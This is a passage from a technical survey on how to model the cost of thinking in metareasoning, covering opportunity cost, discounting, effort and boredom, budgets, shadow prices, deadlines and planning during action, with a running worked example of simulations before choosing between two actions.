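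The fixed point takes only a few iterations to find. With a delay of 100 steps and a starting cost of 0.01 per step, the best boundary is 1, which earns 0.00523 per step. When the cost is set to 0.00523, the best boundary is 2, which earns 0.00531 per step. At a cost of 0.00531, the best boundary is still 2, so the search ends. The agent then earns 0.55 per choice, which equals the combined cost of its 3.6 simulations (0.019) and the 100 steps of delay (0.531).

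The agent thinks longer when rewards are further apart because its time is worth less. At a delay of 1,000 steps, each step is worth about 0.0006 and the best boundary is 6. A slightly wrong boundary makes little difference to earnings. At a delay of 100, an agent that stops at 1 or 3 loses less than 2% of its earnings, so an agent that had to find the best boundary from its earnings alone would need a great many choices.

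### A bonus on every payoff

Suppose the delay stays at 100 steps and every payoff rises by 1. Action A now gives 1.5, and B gives either 2 or 1. The agent gets the extra 1 whatever it chooses, so it has no new reason to learn about B. Under a fixed cost of 0.0053, neither the gain from simulating nor its cost changes, so the best boundary is still 2.

If the cost is the best reward rate, the bonus matters because an agent that chooses faster collects more bonuses. Its reward rate is 0.01500 without simulation, 0.01513 at boundary 1 and 0.01496 at boundary 2. The best boundary therefore falls to 1, and the cost rises to about 0.0151. If the bonus exceeds about 2.28, the cost exceeds 1/36 and the agent should choose without simulating.

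Doubling every payoff gives a second test that separates the two views, with their predictions reversed. If the cost of computation is fixed, the same cost now brings twice as much improvement, so the agent should continue to 3. If the cost of the agent's time is the best reward rate, it doubles along with the payoffs, and the agent should still stop at 2.

| Change at a delay of 100 | Best boundary at a fixed price of 0.0053 | Best boundary when the price is the best reward rate |
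|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Add 1 to every payoff | 2 | 1 |
| Double every payoff | 3 | 2 |

The two views predict different boundaries only if the change in payoffs lasts. If an experimenter adds 1 to the payoffs of a single choice, the agent's long-run reward rate hardly changes, and both views predict a boundary of 2. The agent also has to know about the change, so if it estimates its reward rate from past rewards, its boundary will fall only after it has received the higher payoffs for a while.

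### Discounting as a cost of delay

In many models the agent is impatient. It values a reward that is one step away at only γ times its full amount, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. If thinking has no other cost, the stopping equation becomes

$$V(m)=\max\big\{\,U(m),\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(m')\mid m]\,\big\}.$$

Since γ = 1 − (1 − γ), the second term equals $\mathbb{E}[V(m')\mid m]$ minus a cost of

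$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(m')\mid m].$$

Each step of thinking therefore reduces the agent's current expected reward by a fixed fraction, so the loss is larger for an agent with better prospects.

The running example shows the effect even if the agent makes only one choice. Suppose γ is 0.992. At *k* = 2, the agent can take B, which is worth 0.6. Another simulation would be worth 0.0043 before subtracting its cost of 0.0048, so the agent stops. At *k* = −2, it can take A, which is worth 0.5. Another simulation would be worth 0.0047 before subtracting its cost of 0.0040, so the agent continues, and on this side it doesn't stop until *k* = −3. If every simulation had the same cost, the two boundaries would be equally far from zero.

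Discounting also makes the agent respond to a bonus. At γ = 0.99, an agent that makes a single choice should stop at 2 or −2, but if 1 is added to each payoff, it should stop at 1 or −1. A lower boundary after a bonus is therefore evidence against a constant cost of computation, but it does not establish that the agent uses its reward rate as the cost. A bonus on one choice in a long series can help distinguish discounting from the use of the reward rate, because it hardly affects the reward rate but gives an agent that discounts steeply more to lose by delaying.

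The difference fades when the discount factor is very close to 1 and the agent keeps facing new choices. At a delay of 100 and γ = 0.9999, the agent's future rewards are worth about 53 in total. One step of delay costs a ten-thousandth of that, or 0.0053, the same as the reward-rate price. The evidence about the present choice changes the total by only about 0.1, so it changes the cost by about 0.00001. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *On Average Versus Discounted Reward Temporal-Difference Learning*, prove a related result for programs that learn the value of each state from experience. As the discount factor approaches 1, the differences in value between states approach those that a program learns if it subtracts the average reward instead of discounting. For tasks that repeat in cycles, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* recommends the average-reward approach over discounting.

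### When one price is a fair summary

A modeller can treat the opportunity cost of time as constant if the agent's alternatives stay equally good. An animal's alternatives change as it moves between periods of plenty and scarcity, and Puelma Touzel and colleagues argue that such an animal needs to keep updating its estimate of what time is worth.

The agent must also have many choices ahead of it. Suppose the agent in the running example will be switched off in sixty steps. With a delay of 100, it cannot reach another choice, so it loses nothing by simulating until just before the end. Earlier in a long series of choices, a cost of 0.0053 per step is a good approximation, because each extra step leaves time for slightly fewer choices later.

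Finally, each decision must take up only a small part of the agent's resources. Icard notes that the value of money or time grows more slowly than the amount. Someone with a free day loses little by giving up the first hour but may lose a great deal by giving up the last. Modellers usually assume that the cost is proportional to the time used, which is reasonable for small amounts.

A fixed cost per computation also requires that all computations take the same amount of time. Hay and colleagues cite Harada's *Reinforcement Learning with Time* (1997) for the precise conditions.

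### Vigour and habit

In 2007 Niv and colleagues used the reward rate to explain vigour, the speed at which an animal responds. Otto and Daw (2019), in *The opportunity cost of time modulates cognitive effort*, describe the theory as a trade-off between two costs: a faster response takes harder work, and a slower one uses up time. Suppose, for illustration, that responding after a time τ costs *a*/τ in effort and ρτ in lost reward. The sum is smallest at

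$$\tau=\sqrt{a/\rho}.$$

Under this theory, an animal whose reward rate rises fourfold should respond twice as fast, even if its current action brings no more reward than before. Otto and Daw use the theory to ask when people will make a mental effort.

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, apply the same price to deliberation. In their model an animal can evaluate an action in two ways. Habit supplies an estimate at once, together with a measure of how uncertain it is. Deliberation takes a fixed time τ and, they assume, reveals the action's exact value. The animal deliberates about an action only if

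$$\text{value of perfect information}>\rho\,\tau.$$

The agent calculates the left-hand side from its habitual estimates alone, so it does not have to deliberate to decide whether to deliberate. It estimates ρ with a running average of its own rewards, weighted toward recent ones.

In the running example, perfect information about B is worth 0.083. At a cost of 0.0053 per step, an agent should learn B's chance of success for certain if doing so would take fewer than sixteen steps. Hay and colleagues use the same ratio of value to cost as an upper limit on the average number of simulations. Keramati and colleagues can use it as a decision rule because they assume that deliberation gives the agent perfect information.

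The rule accounts for a well-known finding about rats. If experimenters train a rat moderately to work for a food and then make the food unpleasant, the rat works less for it. After long training, it keeps working. According to Keramati and colleagues, training makes the rat's habitual estimates more certain, so perfect information becomes less valuable until it is no longer worth the delay. Rats also pause at maze junctions to look from one path to the other, but do so less often after extensive training. When a rat has two equally attractive options, its estimates for them overlap however long it has trained. Knowing the exact values could therefore still change its choice, which would explain why such rats remain sensitive to a change in the food.

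Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of perfect information is the weak point. If the rewards for two actions have just been swapped, deliberation may rely on outdated knowledge, and an animal that follows the rule will overestimate what it can learn by deliberating.

Boureau and colleagues propose an even rougher rule for deciding whether to override a habit. The agent should weigh its average reward against the controllability of its surroundings, meaning how much more it can earn by picking the best action than by picking one at random. Where the difference is small, careful choice wastes time. They note that the average reward applies directly only when a decision fully occupies a resource. It may still be a useful proxy for other choices, such as how much working memory to use or whether to use a resource that makes decisions both better and faster, provided that each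 resource contributes more to reward as overall reward rises.

### Effort, fatigue and boredom

Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, argue that people feel this cost as mental effort, although none of the models above requires the agent to feel it. Some mental mechanisms, especially those people use to plan and control their attention, can serve only a few tasks at once, so using them for one task means forgoing their next-best use. Kurzban and colleagues think the feeling of effort is the conscious result of comparing the costs and benefits of the present task, and that it prompts people to invest less in that task. An older, competing explanation is that effort signals that the brain is running out of some physical resource.

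Holton and Holton (2026), in *When do we experience effort?*, object that no single notion of cost fits the cases. Suppose a person reads a difficult book, worth 10 to her, instead of watching television, worth 5. Reading is an effort at first. Then the book turns out to be absorbing, its value rises to 15, and the effort disappears, even though she is still giving up television worth 5. Here the effort seems to depend on how the cost compares with the benefit, but someone who cycles up a steep hill to a party finds the climb hard however good the party promises to be. They also point out that many costs involve no feeling of effort. A child who watches television and neglects her homework risks a telling-off, but watching is not an effort. They propose instead that effort is what people experience when they resist a signal such as pain, hunger or fatigue.

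These cases count against using felt effort to measure the cost of thinking. In the first case, the opportunity cost of reading stays at 5 while the feeling changes. The cases do not count against defining the cost of thinking as opportunity cost, because in Icard's account an agent need not represent that cost, and may represent it as a plain dislike of effort, without thinking of alternatives.

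Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, accept the general approach of Kurzban and colleagues but find it incomplete. They argue that an opportunity-cost model must specify the alternatives and explain why the cost changes over time, since people grow more tired and bored the longer they work. In their model, the agent has two alternatives to continuing its task. It can think through what it already knows, for example by replaying past experiences, which improves its later decisions without new observations, or it can explore to learn about options it has neglected. They identify fatigue with the value of the forgone thinking and boredom with the value of the forgone exploration.

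A standard formula for the value of exploration illustrates why boredom might grow. If an agent has made *n* choices in total and has tried option *i* on $n_i$ of those occasions, the bonus for trying it again is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}.$$

An option the agent has tried ten times in a hundred choices has a bonus of 0.96. If the agent then ignores the option for nine hundred more choices, the bonus rises to 1.18. The agent now gives up more by staying with its present task, even though the task has become no worse. Agrawal and colleagues treat the formula as a rough proxy for how much the agent could learn.

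They reject the depletion theory partly because vision is among the brain's heaviest uses of glucose, so the theory wrongly predicts that recognising faces is more tiring than arithmetic with large numbers. They support their own account with a 2015 experiment in which Helton and Russell interrupted a monotonous monitoring task. People who rested during the interruption did best afterwards, followed by those who spent it on the task that had least in common with monitoring. This fits the idea that people use a break for offline thinking, but a depleted resource would also recover during a break, so the result doesn't decide between the two theories.

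### Whether a separate cost is redundant

If the cost of an option is the value of the best alternative, then choosing the option whose value exceeds its cost is the same as choosing the best option. Icard concedes that a separate cost is redundant when the modeller has a complete list of the uses of a resource. His example is neurons that people use to recognise both words and colours. A theorist interested only in these two tasks can compare ways of organising the neurons directly, by how well each serves both tasks.

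The running example with a delay is such a case. The table of reward rates is enough to find the best boundary, and adding a cost per simulation would lead to a worse choice. An agent that subtracted 0.0053 from its reward for each simulation and then maximised the rate of what was left would count the lost time twice. At a delay of 100, it would stop at a boundary of 1 instead of 2.

Assigning a cost to a resource is useful when nobody can list everything else the agent could do with it. Icard's examples are time and ATP, the molecule that supplies energy to cells. Almost every process in the body uses both, and each minute or molecule is interchangeable with any other. A theorist modeling a single decision cannot also model everything else the agent might do with its next minute, but she can measure how much of the resource the decision uses and treat that amount as a stand-in for the forgone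 alternatives.

For this she needs a rate of exchange. Let $C(\pi)$ be the true cost of running a program π, and $\tilde C(\pi)$ the measured amount of the resource, such as the number of steps. Icard assumes that the two are proportional, so that $\tilde C(\pi)/C(\pi)$ is the same number β for every program. If $U(\pi)$ is how well the program performs its task, its overall value is

$$U(\pi)-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\tilde C(\pi).$$

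Each step is therefore worth 1/β units of reward. In the running example, β is about 188 at a delay of 100, so about 188 steps are worth one unit of reward.

Theorists who study people often choose β to fit the data, which brings back the worry that β is a free parameter. Icard's reply, which applies to any fixed β, is that β must be the same for every program the agent might run. When researchers can measure the agent's reward rate, the opportunity-cost view also requires the fitted β to agree with that rate.

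### An agent with nothing else to do

The view also implies that thinking has no cost for an agent that has no other use for its time. Suppose the agent in the running example can simulate the next B during the delay. At a delay of 100, it can run a hundred simulations without postponing anything. It will then almost always be right about B, and its reward rate rises from 0.0053 to about 0.0058. A commuter who has to stand at the stop until the bus comes is in the same position. Icard describes another example, a mail-sorting machine that reads postcodes with networks that are either fast or accurate. If the machine has the exact arrival time of the next parcel, it should run the most accurate network that will finish in time.

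Boureau and colleagues accept that using a resource costs little if the agent forgoes no other benefit, but they doubt that people are often in this position. Even in a bare laboratory, a participant could daydream, plan lunch or worry about money. Resting, as Agrawal and colleagues describe it, is also a use of time, because the agent spends it thinking about other things. A theorist who sees someone stop early can always explain it by imagining some hidden alternative, so it matters that Agrawal and colleagues state the alternatives in advance and work out how their value changes.

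Thinking can use up other resources even when it doesn't delay action. A robot that thinks while it waits for a door to open delays nothing, but it drains its battery and may have to recharge sooner. Its reward per unit of waiting time does not reflect this drain. A modeller would have to value energy separately, based on what the robot could do later with a fuller battery.

An agent with a single choice to make, unlimited energy, no deadline and no impatience would lose nothing by thinking, and in the running example it would never have a reason to stop. The opportunity-cost view gives a definite stopping rule only if the agent has some other use for the time or energy it spends thinking.

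## The view that the cost may depend on the mental state but not on the world

The opportunity-cost view lets the price of thinking vary with what else the agent could be doing. A price can also vary with the thinking itself. A person's fourth hour on a problem is harder than the first, and a program answers a question cheaply if it has stored the answer to a similar one. A modeller who wants to allow for this, and for nothing outside the agent, makes the cost a function of the mental state *m* and the computation *c* alone. For any two world states *w* and *w*′,

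$$\mathrm{cost}(w,m,c)=\mathrm{cost}(w',m,c).$$

In the running example, the cost may then depend on how many simulations the agent has run, what it remembers of them or how confident it is about B, but not on whether B's true chance of success is 1/3 or 2/3. The true chance still affects the agent's total cost, because it affects which results the agent sees and so which mental states it passes through.

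### Charging for the history of thinking

Tuisov writes the cost of computation *c* as τ(*c*, *H*), a positive number, where *H* is the record of earlier computations and their results. The true state of the environment influences the results but is not an argument of τ. Tuisov also excludes any procedure whose internal steps change the outside world or bring their own rewards, as when a robot plans its next move while still making the last one.

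Tuisov warns that when costs differ between computations, ranking them by value per unit of cost is not optimal in general. Suppose one simulation raises the expected payoff by 0.02 at a cost of 0.002, and another raises it by 0.05 at a cost of 0.02. The first has the better ratio, but an agent that can run only one gains more from the second, a net 0.03 compared with 0.018.

In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) place the same restriction on players in a game. Each player chooses a program, represented as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A complexity function assigns a number to each combination of the program, the part of its input that it reads and the random bits it uses. The number can represent running time, memory or program size. The function therefore assigns the same number to two situations that differ only in what the program has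 not read.

A charge on one kind of computation can overturn results that hold when computation is free. In rock-paper-scissors, Halpern and Pass charge players 1 for a fixed choice and 2 for a random one. Against any opponent, some fixed choice does at least as well on average as a random one and costs 1 less, so neither player randomises. But if both players make fixed choices, at least one of them could do better by switching to the choice that beats the other's. The game therefore has no equilibrium, although it has one when randomising costs nothing extra.

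Halpern and Pass leave the world out of the cost function only to simplify the exposition. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass 2011) makes the cost depend on the world, because an agent may not know how long a program will take, even though its running time on a given input is a mathematical fact. In the paper's example, the agent has to say whether a number is prime. A correct answer earns 10, passing earns 1, and a run of more than 2²⁰ steps (about a million) costs 10. If the agent is sure that the program answers correctly and gives it a 2/3 chance of finishing within that limit, running it has an expected value of 10 − 10/3, or about 6.7. The agent should pass only if the chance of finishing in time is below 1/10.

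### Averaging over what the agent does not know

The best argument for a cost function that doesn't depend on the world is that a modeller can often replace an unknown cost with its average, as in the prime-number calculation, without changing anything that matters to the agent.

Suppose the cost depends on a fixed fact that the agent does not know, and the agent does not observe the costs it incurs while it thinks. Let $m_n$ be its mental state after *n* computations, and let $c_n$ be the computation it performs next. The agent's only information is $m_n$, so whether it continues, and with which computation, depends only on $m_n$. The true cost of the next computation, averaged over all the occasions on which the agent is in state $m_n$, therefore equals its expected cost given the agent's beliefs, written $\overline{\mathrm{cost}}(m_n,c_n)$.

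Adding up the steps until the agent stops after *N* computations gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\mathrm{cost}(w,m_n,c_n)\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\overline{\mathrm{cost}}(m_n,c_n)\Big].$$

The payoff from stopping is already an average over world states, so every stopping rule has the same value whether the modeller uses the true cost or the averaged one. The same rule is therefore best in both models. Decision theorists apply the same reduction to problems with hidden states, replacing those states with the agent's beliefs. Icard discusses the resulting problems as belief MDPs (Markov decision processes).

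The running example shows what the reduction requires. Let each simulation cost 0.01 if B's chance of success is 2/3 and nothing if it is 1/3, and let the agent find out what it owes only after it has acted. At the start the two chances are equally likely, so a simulation costs 0.005 on average. That figure changes as the evidence comes in:

| *k* | Probability of 2/3 | Expected cost of the next simulation |
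|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.111 | 0.0011 |
| −2 | 0.200 | 0.0020 |
| −1 | 0.333 | 0.0033 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.0050 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.0067 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.0080 |

The agent should stop at 2 or −4 here, but at 2 or −2 under a fixed cost of 0.005. Each failure makes it more likely that further simulations are free, so the agent has reason to run more of them before it gives up on B.

| Stops at | Gain before paying | Expected cost | Gain after paying |
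|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or −2 | 0.0500 | 0.0180 | 0.0320 |
| 2 or −3 | 0.0565 | 0.0227 | 0.0337 |
| 2 or −4 | 0.0595 | 0.0257 | 0.0338 |
| 2 or −5 | 0.0610 | 0.0275 | 0.0335 |
| 3 or −4 | 0.0689 | 0.0392 | 0.0297 |

The average cost must be calculated for the agent's current mental state. A modeller who kept the initial average of 0.005 throughout would have the agent stop at −2, and would wrongly assign a value of 0.0274 to the rule that stops at 2 or −4. That rule uses 6.4 simulations on average, but most of the extra simulations occur when B's chance is 1/3 and they cost nothing.

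Some modellers assign a cost to a change of belief itself, measured in bits. The averaging argument assumes only that the agent's beliefs are correct, so it works without that idea. If the agent thinks the two chances are equally likely when 2/3 is far more common, its computation will cost more than it expects.

### When the average is not enough

In the running example, the argument fails if the agent sees each charge as it arises, because one simulation then reveals B's chance. A charge of 0.01 means that the chance is 2/3, and no charge means that it is 1/3. The agent gets the full benefit of perfect information, 0.083, at an average cost of 0.005. Its net gain of 0.078 is more than double the best it could do without seeing the charges. The number *k* alone no longer describes what the agent knows. The modeller can keep the restriction by adding the charges to the mental state, but then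 has to treat each one as evidence as well as a cost.

Seeing the charge does not affect the argument if the charge is independent of B, for instance if a coin toss decides whether a simulation costs 0.01 or nothing. Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz (2025), in *On Cost-Aware Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Random Costs and Action Cancellation*, study a tester whose observations have random costs. If the tester learns each cost only after obtaining the observation, the best trade-offs between cost and error are the same as if every cost equalled its mean.

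They reach a different result when the cost builds up before the observation arrives and the tester can abandon the attempt. The problem still reduces to one with constant costs, but the constant is no longer the mean. Suppose a simulation takes one step nine times in ten and a hundred steps otherwise, an average of 10.9. If an agent restarts any simulation that hasn't finished after one step, it needs an average of 1.11 attempts, and therefore 1.11 steps, to complete one. This assumes that the length of each attempt is drawn independently. If a simulation that was slow once will be slow every time, restarting it doesn't help.

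Averaging also requires the agent's value to be its payoff minus its cost. Halpern and Pass let utility depend on the amount of computation in any way. Suppose a simulation drains either nothing or ten units from a battery, with equal probability, and the battery holds six. The average drain is five, which the battery can supply, but the agent will run out of power half the time.

The world may also change while the agent thinks. For example, simulations might be free at first, with a one in ten chance at each step that they start to cost 0.01 each from then on, without the agent noticing. The expected cost is then 0.0041 for the fifth simulation and 0.0088 for the twentieth, even if the agent is at *k* = 0 before both. The agent can still use an average, but only if its mental state includes a count of the steps it has taken.

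The model has a more serious problem when the agent can act and then think again. A robot may have a reason to drive to a charging point before it plans, but the model cannot represent that reason because its only options are to compute or to stop computing permanently. Tuisov excludes planning during action, so such cases do not arise in the framework.

### Costs that rise and costs paid once

If simulation *n* + 1 costs 0.0025(*n* + 1), the first costs 0.0025, the second 0.005 and the third 0.0075. The mental state is now the pair (*n*, *k*). After one simulation, *k* is 1 or −1. A second simulation returns *k* to 0 with probability 4/9. A third would then improve the agent's choice by 0.028 at a cost of 0.0075, a net gain of 0.0203. 4/9 of 0.0203 is 0.0090, which is more than the second simulation's cost of 0.005, so the agent should run the second simulation.

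After three simulations the agent may again be at 1 or −1. A fourth would cost 0.01, and a fifth would bring a net gain of 0.0153 if the fourth returned the agent to 0. The probability of that return is 4/9, so the expected gain is 0.0068, which is less than the cost of the fourth simulation, and the agent should stop. The stopping boundary has dropped from 2 to 1, so the agent never runs more than three simulations. With a fixed cost of 0.005 per simulation, there is no upper limit on the number it might run.

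The agent is now less accurate when it decides slowly. It stops after two simulations with probability 5/9, and its judgment of B is then right 80% of the time. If it needs a third simulation, it is right only 67% of the time. In statistics, Leifer and Slud (2002) design clinical trials with a cost of experimentation that changes over time, and add a cost for decisions that are correct but late.

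Unlike the cost per simulation, the agent incurs a set-up cost only once, before the first simulation. When each simulation costs 0.005, thinking about B brings a net gain of 0.032 before any set-up cost. A set-up cost below 0.032 leaves the boundary at 2, because it doesn't affect when to stop once the agent has started. If it is higher, the agent should choose without simulating. Halpern and Pass use such a cost to explain why people stay with what they have. Older Harvard professors who already had a health plan switched to new options less often than new colleagues chose them. In some studies, the preference for the status quo grew with the number of alternatives. A set-up cost that rises with the number of alternatives would produce this pattern, because a person with an acceptable plan would be less likely to start comparing.

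One explanation for the weight of first impressions is that each piece of evidence a person reads has an ordinary cost. For example, suppose two agents both stop at 2 or −2, but one starts at 1, a success ahead, and the other at −1, a failure behind. Both are then offered a success followed by two failures. The first agent reaches 2 after the success, takes B and ignores the rest. The second goes to 0, then −1, then −2, and takes A. The agents end up further apart than they began, although the same new evidence was available to both.

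A computation may also be worthwhile because it reduces the cost of later ones. Halpern and Pass describe a secret locked in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits reveals nothing about the secret, so the usual calculation assigns the information no value. Yet it reduces the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million. If the agent in the running example could prepare a faster simulator that cut the cost per simulation from 0.005 to 0.0025, it would stop at 3 and gain 0.047 instead of 0.032, so the preparation would be worth up to 0.015. The myopic rule would never choose the preparation, because it provides no information about B.

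### Costs that shrink

Falling costs can remove the bound on the average number of computations that Hay and colleagues prove for a fixed price. Even when costs vary, an optimal agent's expected total cost cannot exceed the value of perfect information. The last step of their proof, from total cost to the number of computations, requires that no computation costs less than some positive amount $p_{\min}$, so that

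$$p_{\min}\,\mathbb{E}[N]\le\mathbb{E}[\text{total cost}]\le\text{value of perfect information}.$$

If the costs fall toward zero, no such $p_{\min}$ exists and the modeller has nothing to divide by.

To see how badly things can go, let the first simulation cost 0.005, the second 0.0025, and each later one half as much as the one before. An endless series of simulations then costs only 0.01. After *n* simulations, all the remaining ones together cost 0.01/2ⁿ. The agent is most confident if every simulation has given the same result. Even then, perfect information would still be worth

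$$\frac{1}{6(1+2^n)}\;\ge\;\frac{0.083}{2^n},$$

which is at least eight times the cost of simulating forever. Enough further simulations will bring the agent as close as it likes to perfect information, so it always does better by going on for a while than by stopping.

An agent that never stops, however, never acts and never receives a payoff. No optimal rule exists, because any rule can be improved by one that stops later. An agent can get as close as it likes to a gain of 0.073, which is the value of perfect information minus 0.01.

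A modeller can avoid this by setting a minimum cost. With a minimum of 0.0001, an optimal agent runs at most 833 simulations on average. Tuisov requires only that every cost be positive, but his proof that an optimal rule exists assumes a limit on the number of computations, which excludes the endless series.

An infinite total cost for an endless series of simulations is not enough to prove that the average number of simulations is finite. If simulation *n* costs 0.01/*n*, the total cost grows without limit, but only like the logarithm of the number of simulations. The proof then bounds only the average of this logarithm, which can be finite even when the average number of simulations is infinite.

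### Budgets and shadow prices

An agent with a fixed stock of computations may pay nothing for using one, but it has fewer left for later. Hay and colleagues note that a modeller can represent a budget by adding the time or total cost already spent to the mental state. Tuisov does this with the remaining budget *b*. In terms of payoffs, the stopping equation becomes

$$V_b(m)=\max\Big\{U(m),\;\max_{c:\,\tau(c,m)\le b}\mathbb{E}\big[V_{b-\tau(c,m)}(m')\mid m,c\big]\Big\}.$$

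The equation subtracts no cost, but each computation reduces the agent's remaining budget. The resulting loss in later value is the computation's shadow price.

Suppose the agent in the running example has one stock of simulations for two choices, each with its own B. The first simulation it saves for the second choice is worth 0.028, the third 0.012 and the fifth 0.008. Even-numbered simulations are worth nothing because they can produce a tie but cannot make the agent change its mind.

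These figures are the shadow prices of simulating during the first choice. If the agent is at *k* = 1 with four simulations left, the shadow price is zero, so it should continue. With three left, the shadow price is 0.012, which equals the expected gain from continuing. With one left, it is 0.028, and the agent should stop. Whether the agent should stop therefore depends on how many simulations it has left, even when its evidence about B is the same. If the stock had to last for hundreds of choices, using one simulation would hardly change the shadow price of the next, and a fixed price would be a good approximation.

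Shadow prices can jump. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, describe a newspaper company that has a few hours each night to improve its delivery truck routes in three cities. With five hours of computing, it can save at most 2.5, for example by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all six on the third. The sixth hour is therefore worth 1.5, three times the average value of the first five, and it changes the best use of those five.

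Conitzer and Sandholm prove that dividing a budget in this way is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly as the number of problems grows. Dividing the budget is much easier if each extra hour on a problem always adds less benefit than the last. They also study an agent that investigates its possible actions one at a time, with a separate cost for each stage of each investigation. Finding the best first step is NP-hard even when no action needs more than one stage.

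Game-playing programs face this problem whenever they play against a clock. In *Time Management for Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to the Game of Go*, Huang, Coulom and Lin gave their program Erica 40 seconds for a whole game on a 19×19 board, with an automatic loss if it ran out of time. The clock is outside the program, but the program always tracks the remaining time, so a cost that depends on the clock also depends on the mental state.

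The simplest rule tested spends a fixed fraction of the remaining time on each move. With a fraction of 1/20, Erica won 13% of its games against another program, GNU Go. With 1/80, it won 43%, although it used only 27 seconds per game instead of 37. At 1/20, the first twenty moves use up 26 of the 40 seconds. Time spent on the opening had a high shadow price because it left Erica little time for the difficult fights in the middle of the game.

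Huang and colleagues then made three changes. Shifting time from the opening to the middle game raised the share of wins to 47%. Next, Erica searched 50% longer when the move it had examined most was not the one it currently rated highest, which raised the share to 55%. Finally, it doubled its search time when it was losing, which raised the share to 60%. Each figure comes from 500 games and has a margin of about two percentage points. The last change makes sense because saving time for later moves is of little use when the program is already losing.

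Thinking during the opponent's turn uses none of Erica's own time, so it has no shadow price. It raised Erica's share of wins from 55% to 67% when the rule for losing positions was not in use. Huang and colleagues caution that the benefit may be smaller against other opponents, because GNU Go had no time limit and took longer than Erica.

### Deadlines known and unknown

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, ask which program is best for a given machine in a given environment, where the environment determines the cost of delay. Their example is a mail-sorting machine that must finish each letter before the next arrives. It has several reading procedures, each with a known running time and an average quality. The machine can't use the results of one procedure to predict how well another will do.

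A machine that knows its deadline should run the best procedure that will finish in time. With a fixed cost per second, it should run the single procedure whose quality minus the cost of its running time is highest. Russell and Subramanian add that a fixed cost per second can only approximate the true cost over short periods, because payoffs have a finite range and so losses cannot grow forever.

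With a random deadline, it may be better to run several procedures in turn. They give an example with three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten seconds, and when it comes the machine uses the best result it has. Running the procedures in order gives an average quality of

$$0.5\times0.2+0.3\times0.5=0.25,$$

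because the deadline falls between the second and seventh seconds with probability 0.5 and after the seventh with probability 0.3. The third procedure never finishes. Running only the second procedure also gives 0.25, so the quick one adds nothing here. If its quality were 0.3 instead of 0.2, running it first would raise the average to 0.30.

This machine gets a warning when the deadline arrives and can still act on it, so it loses nothing by continuing to think. Adding a better procedure at the end of the sequence therefore never hurts. An agent that gets no warning can lose everything by thinking one step too long.

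Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, study that second kind of agent. It has to decide which of two hypotheses is true, and it incurs a cost *c* for each step and a penalty *d* if the deadline passes before it decides. It knows how likely the deadline is to fall at each time but not when it will fall. The deadline is a fact about the world, but averaging over the possible deadlines gives a cost that depends on elapsed time. The hazard, $h_t$, is the probability that the deadline falls at the next step, given that it has not yet passed. The expected cost of a further step is *c* plus $h_t$ times what the agent would lose by missing the deadline.

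Frazier and Yu conclude that the agent should accept weaker and weaker evidence as time passes. Their proof compares a deadline with the same deadline postponed by one step, and assumes that the postponed one is never more urgent. This is true only if the hazard never falls. The assumption suits a deadline expected at about a certain time, like those in Frazier and Yu's simulations.

They also state that if the deadline is certain to come eventually, there must be a time after which the agent should decide whatever the evidence. The proof assumes that the hazard approaches 1, and the claim is false if the hazard is constant. Suppose the hazard is 0.01, the penalty is 2, each step costs 0.001, a wrong decision costs 1, and each observation points to the true hypothesis with probability 2/3. An agent that considers the two hypotheses equally likely expects to lose 0.5 if it guesses now and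 0.351 if it makes one more observation first. These expected losses are the same after a thousand steps as at the start, so the agent should still make another observation.

A constant hazard has the same effect as discounting. If the agent in the running example gets nothing once the deadline passes, and the hazard is 0.008, each step multiplies its expected payoff by 0.992. It should stop at 2 or −3, as it would with a discount factor of 0.992, and these boundaries do not change over time.

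If the hazard falls, the agent should demand more evidence as time passes. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the chance of an interruption at every step is 0.1 or 0.001. The hazard is about 0.05 at first. After 21 steps without an interruption, the agent thinks 0.1 is much less likely, and the hazard is about 0.011. If the agent is one success ahead, it should stop and take B after its first simulation but keep simulating after its 21st.

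## The view that the cost depends on the state of the world

In the deadline problems, the agent can only keep thinking or make its final choice. Many agents can also do something else first and think later. A pedestrian who is unsure of the way can finish crossing the road before she looks at her map, because stopping to think is much more dangerous in traffic than on the pavement. On this view, the cost of thinking depends partly on where and when the agent does it, so the cost function keeps all its arguments, cost(*w*, *m*, *c*).

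*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a drone that has to plan in mid-air. Gravity pulls on it while it plans, so it must either use energy to hover or end up somewhere else by the time it finishes. A Mars rover that plans as a sandstorm approaches uses power and risks damage.

A critic may reply that such agents usually know where they are, so their location is part of their mental state, and that averaging handles any uncertainty about it. That is correct for the cost of the next step, but a model whose only options are to compute or to stop for good omits the agent's influence on later costs. The agent can move to a place where computation costs less. The world can also carry it somewhere with a higher cost while it thinks.

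### Planning as a do-nothing action

Lin and colleagues begin with an ordinary planning problem. An agent moves between world states by taking actions, each of which has a cost, and tries to reach a goal at the lowest average total cost. The agent can plan only while it performs an action called NOP, short for "no operation". The modeller specifies NOP like any other action, by giving its cost in each world state and the probability of each world state that may follow.

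The planner can be any program that improves a plan step by step and recommends an action whenever the agent interrupts it. The planner's complete internal condition is the agent's mental state *m*. A state of the metalevel problem is now a pair (*w*, *m*), and in each pair the agent either performs the action *a* that its current plan recommends or performs NOP and improves the plan. If *C* is the cost of an action and *J*(*w*, *m*) is the lowest total cost the agent can expect from that point on, then

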